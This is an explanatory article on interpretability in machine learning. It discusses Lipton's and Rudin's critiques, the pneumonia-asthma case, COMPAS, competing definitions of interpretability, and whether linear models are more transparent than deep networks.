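# Lipton and Rudin on interpretability: what it means to understand a machine-learning model, and whether explanations provide it

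## Black-box models and the call to explain them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from patterns in past data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models to estimate who will fall ill, default on a loan or commit another crime. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people see the prediction but cannot follow how the model arrived at it. A large research field, called interpretable or explainable machine learning, tries to make models understandable to people. The computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin wrote the field's best-known critiques. Lipton argued in 2016 that researchers had never settled what "interpretable" meant, and Rudin argued from 2018 onwards that explaining a black box after the fact is the wrong approach when the stakes are high.

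### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a multi-institution project from the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals could use these predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay.

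The project used supervised learning. A learning algorithm uses many past cases, each with inputs (age, blood pressure, a history of asthma) and a known outcome (the patient died or survived), to produce a model that predicts the outcome of a new case from its inputs. The cases it learns from are the training data. Since a model can do well on those by memorising them, researchers hold back other cases, the test data, and judge the model by its score on them. One of the pneumonia datasets covered 14,199 patients, 9,847 of them for training and 4,352 for testing.

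The methods differed in the form of model they produced. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights, which the algorithm chooses to fit the training data. Asthma raises the predicted risk if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts the score s into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of −2.2 gives about 10%. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Rule-based models are similar, but consist of if-then statements. A neural network sends the inputs through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer,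 applies a simple nonlinear function to it and passes the result on. The network has a great many weights, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a doctor could name.

The neural networks predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the other it was higher by about 0.02. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

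The researchers changed their minds because of a less accurate model. A rule learner, working on the same problem, had produced the rule that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about it. According to Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

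Test scores could not have revealed this problem, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same prompt care. Asthma went with survival among them too, so a model that relied on the pattern scored better. The harm would have begun only when hospitals used the model and sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, without the treatment that had made their risk low. Lipton (2016) cites the case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and argues that people generally ask for interpretability when test-set performance does not reflect the consequences of real use. Whether the pattern counts as an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to include it.

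The researchers had not found the asthma pattern inside the neural network, but they reasonably inferred it was there because a more accurate model was unlikely to have missed what the rule learner had picked up. They knew ways to fix this fault, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults that no rule had revealed. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to rate them as safe. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find its weight on asthma and change it.

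Two decades later Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a generalized additive model. This is a linear model in which a curve replaces each weight, so that predicted risk can stay flat up to the age of 50 and climb steeply after 66. People can inspect each curve as a graph. Their model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs, and reached an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Like the older models, it had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the asthma graph showed this plainly, and an expert could delete the term or redraw its curve. Other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk too, probably for similar reasons. The researchers in the 1990s had noticed neither.

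The model's readable form let people who knew some medicine catch the dangerous pattern, but it didn't stop the model from learning that pattern in the first place. The repaired model may score a little worse on the test patients, since the pattern was true of them.

### Too complicated, or secret

The pneumonia network was opaque even to the people who built it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for models that are opaque because they are proprietary. Some models are both.

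Rudin's main example of secrecy without much complexity is COMPAS, a score American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but Rudin judges from the published documentation that people could follow the formula if they were allowed to see it. Another of her examples is a BreezoMeter model that Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and residents reported ash on their cars. Rudin writes that outsiders will never find out why.

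Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. Disclosure would let outsiders see how COMPAS works, but it would not have helped with the pneumonia network, whose builders already had all its weights. When a model is complicated but public, outsiders at least know which inputs it uses and can experiment on it. With a secret model, they may be unable even to run their own cases. Secrecy can also lead to complexity. A company that makes its money from a secret formula has a reason to make it long, because rivals can reconstruct a short one from its outputs.

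### Accuracy first, understanding afterwards

The idea that accurate models must be hard to read is older than Lipton's and Rudin's critiques. The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman gave it its classic form in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001), which divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, to which he assigned 98% of them, assumed a formula for how nature had produced the data, estimated the numbers in it and drew conclusions from them. The second, to which Breiman belonged, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well on test data. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a random forest, in which many trees vote on the answer, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model worked.

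Rudin disputes the premise that simplicity and accuracy conflict. Most recently, in a direct reply to Breiman, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she calls the conflict "not generally true". But by then Breiman's order of work had become something like official policy. On 10 August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the programme aimed to help users of AI systems, such as an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from an algorithm, understand those systems and trust them to the right degree. The agency assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability.

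DARPA left several routes open. Researchers could alter neural networks to learn more explainable features, treat any existing model as a black box and infer a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs, or build models that were interpretable to begin with. For this last route, the agency cited rule lists that Rudin had helped to devise. It thought such models worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal".

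New European data-protection rules appeared to promise people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions about them. Lipton asked how anyone would prove that such an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

### The two critics

Lipton began writing about interpretability as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, with *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an essay for the data-science website KDnuggets. The essay disputed the common claim that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are not. He gave the example of a linear model that diagnoses diabetes from a million inputs, with the evidence spread thinly across all of them. Naming the few largest weights would hardly describe what the model does. In 2016 he turned the essay into a paper for a workshop on human interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning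 in New York. This version sorts the different meanings of "interpretability".

A revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* appeared in 2018 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. It is more cautious about the asthma story, adding "presumably" before the medical explanation. It also adds a more everyday example of a model that passes its test for the wrong reason. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of pictures, an image classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will do very well on held-out pictures from the same collection.

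Rudin, who is at Duke University, came to the subject through her work, from 2007, on predicting which manholes in New York City would catch fire or explode. She used repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. Elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression on these data, and engineers could question the simple models. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she recalls that the power company's staff saw one model relying on the number of neutral cables and objected that this made no sense. They were right, and the fault was in the database. As in the asthma case, experts in the field who were not experts in machine learning caught a problem because they could see what the model depended on.

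Rudin set out her position in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a paper for a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference. She already claimed there that explanations misdescribe the models they accompany. The version most people cite is the expanded article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019. In it, Rudin made the stronger claim that explanations of black boxes *must* be wrong. She also turned a side remark about typing errors in COMPAS into one of her main objections. With more than 130 factors to enter, an error rate of 1% would put at least one mistake into more than half of the surveys.

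Lipton argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, so calling a model interpretable conveys little unless the speaker says which one they mean and what purpose it serves. He adds that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use inherently interpretable models, which designers constrain so that people can follow the actual computation. She opposes relying on a black box together with a second model that purports to explain it, because the explanation may not match what the black box computes.

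Lipton's and Rudin's positions are in tension over simple models. Rudin often recommends a simple model, and her best-known example predicts rearrest with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. Lipton denies that rule lists are interpretable just because of their form. His objection hardly applies to a list of only three rules, and Rudin herself says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and that using few variables helps in some fields and not in others. Larger models are harder cases. Alongside the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same additive form, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They call it intelligible because a doctor can read off the terms that matter most for a given patient. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could work through the whole calculation from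 the inputs in reasonable time, and it is hard to see how this model would pass.

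## Lipton's argument that interpretability has no single meaning

Lipton begins by observing that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. He suggests that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the word has no settled definition and claims that use it only look scientific. He finds that authors want interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and that they disagree about what makes a model interpretable. Some point to a small number of terms in the model, some to inputs with plain meanings, and others to pictures or sentences that accompany the outputs. He concludes that the word covers several concepts, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which one they mean.

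That rule would change what researchers have to show in a paper. They can directly demonstrate a claim that people can follow how the model works. If they offer explanations of its outputs instead, they have to state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they serve that purpose. "Our model is interpretable" might become "a nurse can work out this score by hand in a minute", or "doctors who see these explanations catch more of the model's mistakes". Readers could check either claim, but each would need its own evidence.

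### What test scores leave out

Researchers can compute a model's test score without understanding how the model works. Lipton reasons that if people also ask for an interpretation, the score must be missing something they care about. Some goals are hard to express as a number. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to find productive people ethically and legally, but can't write ethics as a formula. A medical researcher may want to know what causes a disease, while the training procedure rewards any pattern that predicts the disease. Conditions can also change after training, and sometimes using the model changes them, as in the pneumonia case.

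Stated this generally, the diagnosis is close to true by definition, since accuracy does not measure whatever people want beyond accurate predictions. It is useful because it leads us to ask whether an explanation would supply what is missing. Sometimes a better score would do instead. Lipton suggests that richer training objectives could close part of the gap, for instance by penalizing some kinds of error more than others. In the pneumonia case, a readable model could only show doctors where to look, and the doctors supplied the missing fact.

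In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly trace the demand for interpretability to "incompleteness", meaning that people could not write down everything they wanted from the system. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can estimate how unsure they are of a missile's position, but they cannot do so for a danger that nobody has thought of. One of their examples of incompleteness is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. By the same reasoning, a system may need no explanation if its mistakes matter little, as in choosing advertisements, or if people have studied and tested it enough to rely on it, as with aircraft collision avoidance.

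### Five aims that call for different evidence

Lipton groups people's reasons for wanting interpretable models into five categories: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. A model or explanation that serves one of these aims can fail to serve another.

Trust itself has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is usually right, good test results are enough and nobody needs to understand the model. If it means feeling at ease, a plausible explanation may be enough, even a false one. A more demanding meaning is willingness to hand over control, which depends on *which* cases the model gets wrong. If a doctor and a model each misdiagnose the same 10 patients in 100, the hospital loses no accuracy by letting the model decide. But if they misdiagnose different patients, a doctor who checks the model could catch its mistakes, so the hospital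 has a reason to keep her involved. Putting people at ease can also work against fairness. Lipton gives the example of admissions officials who attributed their decisions to qualities such as "leadership". Journalists and social scientists found that such reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that a model people can follow gives them a basis for deciding whether to trust it, and may give them grounds for distrust.

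Researchers interested in causality examine models for clues about causes, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. A model that has learned only associations cannot establish that one thing causes another, because an unmeasured factor may cause both. It can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test by experiment or defend with strong assumptions. A model can be informative without helping to identify causes. Suppose a model predicts which hospital patients will get worse partly from whether a doctor has ordered an urgent scan. The order is a useful warning sign for the ward, but cancelling the scan would not stop a patient from getting worse.

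Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions differ from those of its training data. The usual test data cannot establish this, so researchers need trials under the new conditions or good knowledge of what will change. Lipton's examples include image classifiers that fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Improving transfer to one setting can make a model less informative in another. Removing the asthma pattern, for instance, makes the pneumonia model safer for deciding hospital admissions but less useful to an insurer.

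Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who makes the final decision. The extra information serves its purpose if that person decides better with it than with the prediction alone. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the advice may be good, but she cannot combine it with what she already knows. A diagnostic system could help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even without revealing how it reached its prediction. But a patient who suspects a mistake would find nothing in those cases to dispute.

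Lipton's last aim, fair and ethical decisions, includes being able to dispute a decision. He argues that a useful explanation must give reasons that someone could show to be false, along with a way to change the decision if they are false. Accuracy gives little assurance of fairness, since accurate crime forecasts may still lead police to keep returning to neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily. Credit scoring shows how openness to challenge can conflict with transferability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Borrowers who know what affects their score can correct a wrong entry in their records. They can also request a higher credit limit, which improves their debt ratio and raises their score without making them better able to repay. If many people do this, the score becomes a worse guide to who will repay.

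### Transparency and explanations after the fact

Lipton divides the proposed routes to interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the whole model, its individual parts or its training procedure works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's outputs that a separate procedure produces after training. It might be a sentence, an image with the influential regions highlighted, or a list of similar cases. Such an explanation can be useful without describing how the model works. Lipton acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp, since some post-hoc techniques try to establish what a model's parameters do.

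Humans offer only post-hoc explanations of their decisions, not transparency. People sometimes call human decision-makers interpretable because they can give reasons for what they do, but nobody can follow the workings of a brain, and the process by which a person decides may differ from the process by which they explain the decision. Someone who rejects a neural network for its lack of transparency, yet accepts a doctor's judgement, therefore needs another reason for treating them differently. Possible reasons are that a patient can question a doctor and a court can hold her responsible, though neither makes her reasoning transparent.

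### Whether varied usage shows ambiguity

Varied usage alone does not show that a word has several meanings. People want money for many reasons, but it is still one thing. Doctors judge health by blood pressure, weight and sleep without giving "health" three meanings. Lipton's two explanations also leave out the possibility that authors share a rough concept but leave parts of it unstated. A shop may be nearby for a driver but not for someone on foot, yet "nearby" is not ambiguous. "Interpretable" could similarly mean "understandable to a certain person for a certain purpose".

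Conflicting verdicts are better evidence of ambiguity. A human expert counts as interpretable if giving reasons is enough, but not if people must be able to follow the expert's actual thought process. Someone who thinks interpretability is a single concept could reply that learning the actual process is just one more purpose, and how people use the word probably cannot settle that dispute by itself. Lipton's practical advice holds either way, because a claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom and for what purpose. That incompleteness doesn't justify his suggestion that such claims are "quasi-scientific", since readers can often work out the missing details from context.

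Lipton supported his account of usage with examples and did not count how many papers used each meaning. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 researchers and practitioners who work on explaining language software about the two terms "interpretability" and "explainability". Seven thought the terms were interchangeable. Yet ten associated interpretability with a model's inner workings, and ten associated explainability with the reasons for its outputs. The group therefore agreed more than its split over the words suggests, and its distinction was close to Lipton's. The academics varied more in their terms than the practitioners did. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

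### Attempts at a general definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if someone can explain it, or present it, in terms that people understand. They concede that nobody has a formal definition of explanation, so their definition passes the difficulty on. Their main proposal is to measure how well an explanation or a model serves people, in one of three ways:

- Experts do the real job with its help. For example, researchers check whether doctors make better diagnoses.
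- Ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a new input or choosing the better of two explanations.
- Researchers measure a stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree, with no people involved. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in tracks what people understand.

This fits Lipton's demand that claims come with a stated purpose and evidence. Some of the simpler tasks are weak evidence, though, because people who choose the explanation they prefer may choose the most soothing one. Lipton saw the same danger in university admissions.

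Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest a way to investigate whether interpretability is one thing or several. Researchers would build a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. They would then look for a few underlying factors that explain the results. If a single factor explained them, the case for a single concept would be much stronger. If methods that helped with one kind of task were useless for another, Lipton's view would gain support. Building the table would take a lot of work, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

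Others have tried to define interpretability directly. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch and colleagues (2019) propose three standards instead of one: how well the model predicts, how well the interpretation describes what the model has learned, and how relevant the interpretation is to its audience. They acknowledge that only the first is easy to measure. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) defines it as any use of machine learning that yields human-understandable insight into the data, the model or its outputs. That definition covers nearly everything people have called interpretable, so it cannot settle disputes over what the term means.

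Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a mathematical definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's symbols into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

In words, running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Their toy example uses the digits zero and one. The model receives two numbers, standing for "is a one" and "is red", and returns 1 if the digit is even. Given (0, 0), it returns 1, or "even". A user who hears "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even, so the two results match.

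On this definition, a model is partly interpretable if the routes agree for only some inputs. Checking every input is usually impractical, since even 100 black-or-white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different pictures. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose models that first reduce the input to a few concepts the user recognises, then predict from those concepts alone. They present their work as an answer to the claim that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability will never exist.

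The definition is precise, but it leaves much of the dispute unresolved. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. So readers still learn little from the claim that a model is interpretable until someone specifies the user, much as Lipton argued. The equation also compares only final answers, so a user could satisfy it by predicting every output correctly through reasoning quite unlike the model's. Many people who ask for interpretability, however, want to know how the model itself reached its answers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) assumes from the start that users and models exchange information in a formal language and that people can handle only expressions of limited complexity.

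Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, draw on philosophical accounts of scientific explanation to argue that neural networks are already explainable. In one standard account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. A network's output can be deduced in this way from its input and its calculations. Adding more calculations makes the deduction longer and harder for people to understand, but it remains valid. They propose that interpretation means turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, one might replace the symbol v with "radiologically white tissue" throughout an explanation of a breast-cancer classifier, or narrow the explanation to a single patient.

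Erasmus and colleagues agree with Lipton that scientists use the word "interpretability" inconsistently, but they think one account can cover most of the uses. Their account does cover both transparency and post-hoc explanation. However, it relies on the phrase "easier to understand", which they say depends on the person, so its meaning still varies. It also accepts interpretations that only approximate the original explanation, so a user still has to check whether a particular interpretation is exact.

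### Managing without a general definition

Rudin thinks a general definition is unnecessary. Researchers measure predictive performance in dozens of ways, including accuracy, AUC and sensitivity, and choose the one that suits the problem. She argues that they should treat interpretability in the same way. Rudin and colleagues build the choice into training, by having the algorithm look for the model that minimises

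average prediction error + C × interpretability penalty

The penalty might be the number of rules in the model, and C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to reduce that penalty. For tables of medical or criminal records, the penalty usually favours models with few terms. This wouldn't make sense for photographs, because a classifier isn't easier to understand when it uses only a few pixels.

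The comparison with accuracy supports Lipton's argument more than it rebuts it, because a researcher who reports an AUC has named an exact measure, and Lipton asks for the same precision about interpretability. The comparison is also imperfect, because anyone can compute an AUC from predictions and outcomes, but the number of rules in a model indicates how well people understand it only if someone has checked that they find shorter models easier. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model by constraints that make it, its predictions or the data "more easily understood by humans", so their approach still relies on a general idea of understanding.

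Lipton wants people to qualify the word "interpretability", but Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further and would have them talk about the underlying goals wherever possible. She argues first that the term has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. Her second argument would hold even if someone found a good definition. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. When they describe the problem as a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook others. For example, a bank can check whether its lending model treats two groups differently by comparing the model's decisions on applications that are otherwise alike, without interpreting the model.

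Erasmus and colleagues reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining interpretability. A more serious difficulty with Krishnan's advice is that tests for particular goals work only when people know what to test for. The pneumonia researchers feared faults that nobody had thought of. In discussing safety, Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise point out that engineers cannot list every way a complex system might fail. Krishnan's advice therefore works well when testing for discrimination between known groups, but less well when people inspect a model to discover what they should worry about.

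Lipton's later remarks move some way towards Krishnan's position. In a 2017 follow-up, he criticised the common argument that "the doctor just won't accept" a black box. He wanted researchers to ask what doctors and others would not accept, and whether their demands were reasonable. He urged the field to move past the word "interpretable", choose which definitions to work on, and address the ethical question of which ones matter. In *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from December 2023, Lipton and Chai call the subject a "waste-basket taxon", a biologists' term for a group that holds whatever fits nowhere else. They keep nearly the same five aims but add that, to interpret a model, people need a theory of what it represents, what its variables measure and what question it should answer. Interpretability, they write, is "not a condiment" to be added afterwards. This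 claim is stronger than the 2016 paper's, because it implies that nobody can interpret a model by examining the model alone.

### Whether usage has settled

A newer term shows how quickly meanings can multiply. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of research that looks inside neural networks, now mostly language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses of the label:

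- research that finds the cause-and-effect steps inside a network that lead from input to output
- any research that describes a network's internals
- any research by the community that grew up around the term
- all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his study of small circuits within image networks from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output and which many researchers had come to doubt. In 2021, researchers in his line of work turned to language models, which others had studied for years with similar goals and methods. Many of the newcomers were motivated by worries about the dangers of AI, and they published mostly on blogs and forums. "Mechanistic" came to indicate who had done the research. For example, in a popular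 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda classed activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see what changes, as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Established researchers later adopted the label too, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest they did so partly to attract students and grant money.

This term is more clearly ambiguous than "interpretable", because "finds causes inside a network" and "comes from this community" are different meanings whatever the audience or purpose. Researchers explicitly defined the term in 2021, but its meaning drifted anyway. Lipton's remedy of stating a definition in each paper helps readers of that paper, but it does not stop terms from changing meaning across the field.

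Researchers also use the older terms, interpretability and explainability, inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish the two while others use them interchangeably, often following the intuitions of their own discipline. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, propose a distinction for physicists. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether people can understand, at least roughly, how it gets from inputs to outputs. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and whether people can connect what they have understood to existing knowledge. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable with the right or the wrong gravitational constant, because its form is the same. An image network is interpretable but not explainable if physicists can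 describe the patterns that part of it responds to but can't relate them to any physical quantity. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because people must understand something about it before they can connect it to physics.

The proposal is clear, but other groups distinguish the two words differently. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed took explainability to concern a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it. Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that imitates a black box. Those interviewees would find a model that is explainable but not interpretable ordinary, whereas Rudin objects to exactly that kind of model, and the physicists would consider it close to a contradiction.

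## Transparency in three senses, and whether simple models have it

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency: that of the whole model, of its parts, and of its training. A model may have one without the others.

### The whole model, its parts and its training

A model is simulatable if a person, given its inputs and parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. How long is reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

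A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might express how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. A model whose inputs are anonymous columns or elaborate combinations of measurements fails this test, however short its formula is.

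A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand it well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will reach a unique solution even on data nobody has seen yet. Such a proof would reassure a company that retrains its model automatically every night. In his KDnuggets essay, Lipton noted that people outside machine learning seldom mean this when they ask for interpretability. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds that they may still need it, because facts about training can help explain a prediction to someone who isn't interested in training.

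Lipton splits simulatability further, into the total size of the model and the number of steps needed for one prediction. In a decision tree these can differ greatly. A full tree with 20 levels contains 2²⁰ − 1 questions, which is more than a million, but the prediction for any one patient uses only 20 of them. A nurse could check a single prediction in minutes, though nobody could read the whole tree and say which kinds of patient it rates as high-risk. In a linear model the two measures coincide, because every prediction uses every weight.

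The comparison of four models below assumes ten seconds for each multiplication and the addition that follows it. The linear models use least-squares fitting, and the network has five inputs, three hidden units and one output.

| Model | Total size | One prediction by hand | Do the parts have plain meanings? | What can people prove about training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 variables | 6 numbers | 5 multiplications, under a minute | Yes, if the inputs do | It finds the best weights, and they are unique unless some inputs duplicate others |
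| Linear, 10,000 variables | 10,001 numbers | 10,000 multiplications, about 28 hours | Yes, if the inputs do | It finds best-fitting weights, but they may not be unique |
| Decision tree, 20 levels | Up to 1,048,575 questions | 20 questions, a few minutes | Yes, if the inputs do | The steps are repeatable, but the usual method need not find the best tree |
| Small neural network | 22 numbers | 18 multiplications, about 3 minutes | The inputs may, but the hidden units usually don't | Very little in general, and different starting weights can produce different networks |

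Only the five-variable model does well in all three senses. The small network is far easier to simulate than the large linear model, but few people could say what its hidden units stand for. Lipton's claim that training a linear model reaches a unique solution holds only under certain conditions. With 10,000 variables and 2,000 patients, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so the designer has to add something, such as a penalty on large weights, to single one out.

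### When a readable weight changes sign

Linear models seem to do best on decomposability, since each weight belongs to one input. Lipton warns against relying on this, because a weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. He points out that the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

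Suppose a town has 1,000 old people, most of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, most of them not:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In each age group, vaccinated people have half the flu risk of unvaccinated people. Across the whole town they catch flu more often, because most of them are old. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only input gives vaccination a weight of about +0.41. When the model also includes age group, the weight becomes about −0.80. Both weights correctly describe an association in the data. But an official who took +0.41 for the effect of the vaccine might stop offering it. If the vaccine halves the risk, flu cases among the old would then rise from 120 to 200.

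Lipton's 2015 essay gives a similar example. If a diabetes model that uses sugar intake also includes blood glucose, a much better predictor, the weight shifts from sugar intake to glucose. Sugar intake can even end up with a negative weight, although one would expect it to raise the risk.

A neural network trained without age would also rate vaccinated people as more likely to catch flu, so the example doesn't favour networks. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts that the problem is real but says it concerns understanding the world *with* a model, which differs from understanding the model. Someone who sees the weight of +0.41 knows exactly how the model treats a vaccinated person. The distinction is fair, but doctors and officials often want to learn about the world, and they are more likely to try when a weight looks easy to read. The weight of −0.80 describes the difference between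 vaccinated and unvaccinated people *of the same age group*. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the people compared would have to match on all the other inputs.

Weights can also mislead when no relevant input is missing. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test on mortality data in which only age and body-mass index should have mattered. As the true relationship became more curved, a linear model began to use irrelevant inputs, presumably because they helped it approximate the curve. A model made of many decision trees was preferable even where the two had the same test accuracy.

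This problem affects linear models more than Rudin's proposal. Her simple models fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and they include additive models with curves and carefully optimised trees. She calls plain linear models "overly simplistic" and knows of no model in health care or criminal justice for which a straight-line dependence on age would be appropriate. Curves would remove the misfit, but the vaccination weight could still change sign.

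### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton concludes that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable than deep networks, because a network can do better in at least one sense. He grants that linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. But they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs, and decomposability when those inputs are heavily processed.

To predict as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs inputs that specialists have heavily processed. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data that people can recognise, such as the words of a document. In text analysis, specialists may replace word counts with scores that also reflect how rare each word is, then compress thousands of scores into a smaller number of mixtures. The linear model's weights then apply to these mixtures, which may mean nothing to a reader. The designer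 therefore has to choose between understandable inputs and an understandable training algorithm. Lipton cites his own work with two colleagues on hospital records, where linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, only by losing decomposability.

Lipton adds that networks learn internal representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases, which helps with some post-hoc explanations. He concedes that linear models have a better record in the study of nature, though he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

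The best argument against Lipton is that, given the same inputs, a linear model is at least as transparent as a deep network in all three senses. A linear classifier is a neural network without hidden layers, and adding those layers adds arithmetic, introduces units with no plain meaning and removes the guarantees about training. Lipton's counterexamples all give the linear model either far more inputs than the network or different ones. His trade-off also gives networks too much credit, because his definition of decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a deep network that reads plain words satisfies only the part about inputs.

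Räz adds that in a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect on the score in every case. Even if the model has 10,000 variables, a doctor can look up one weight and learn what ten more points of blood pressure would do to any patient's score. In a network, that effect depends on the patient's other values. Räz agrees that models become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, but this happens to every kind of model, so it gives no reason to prefer networks.

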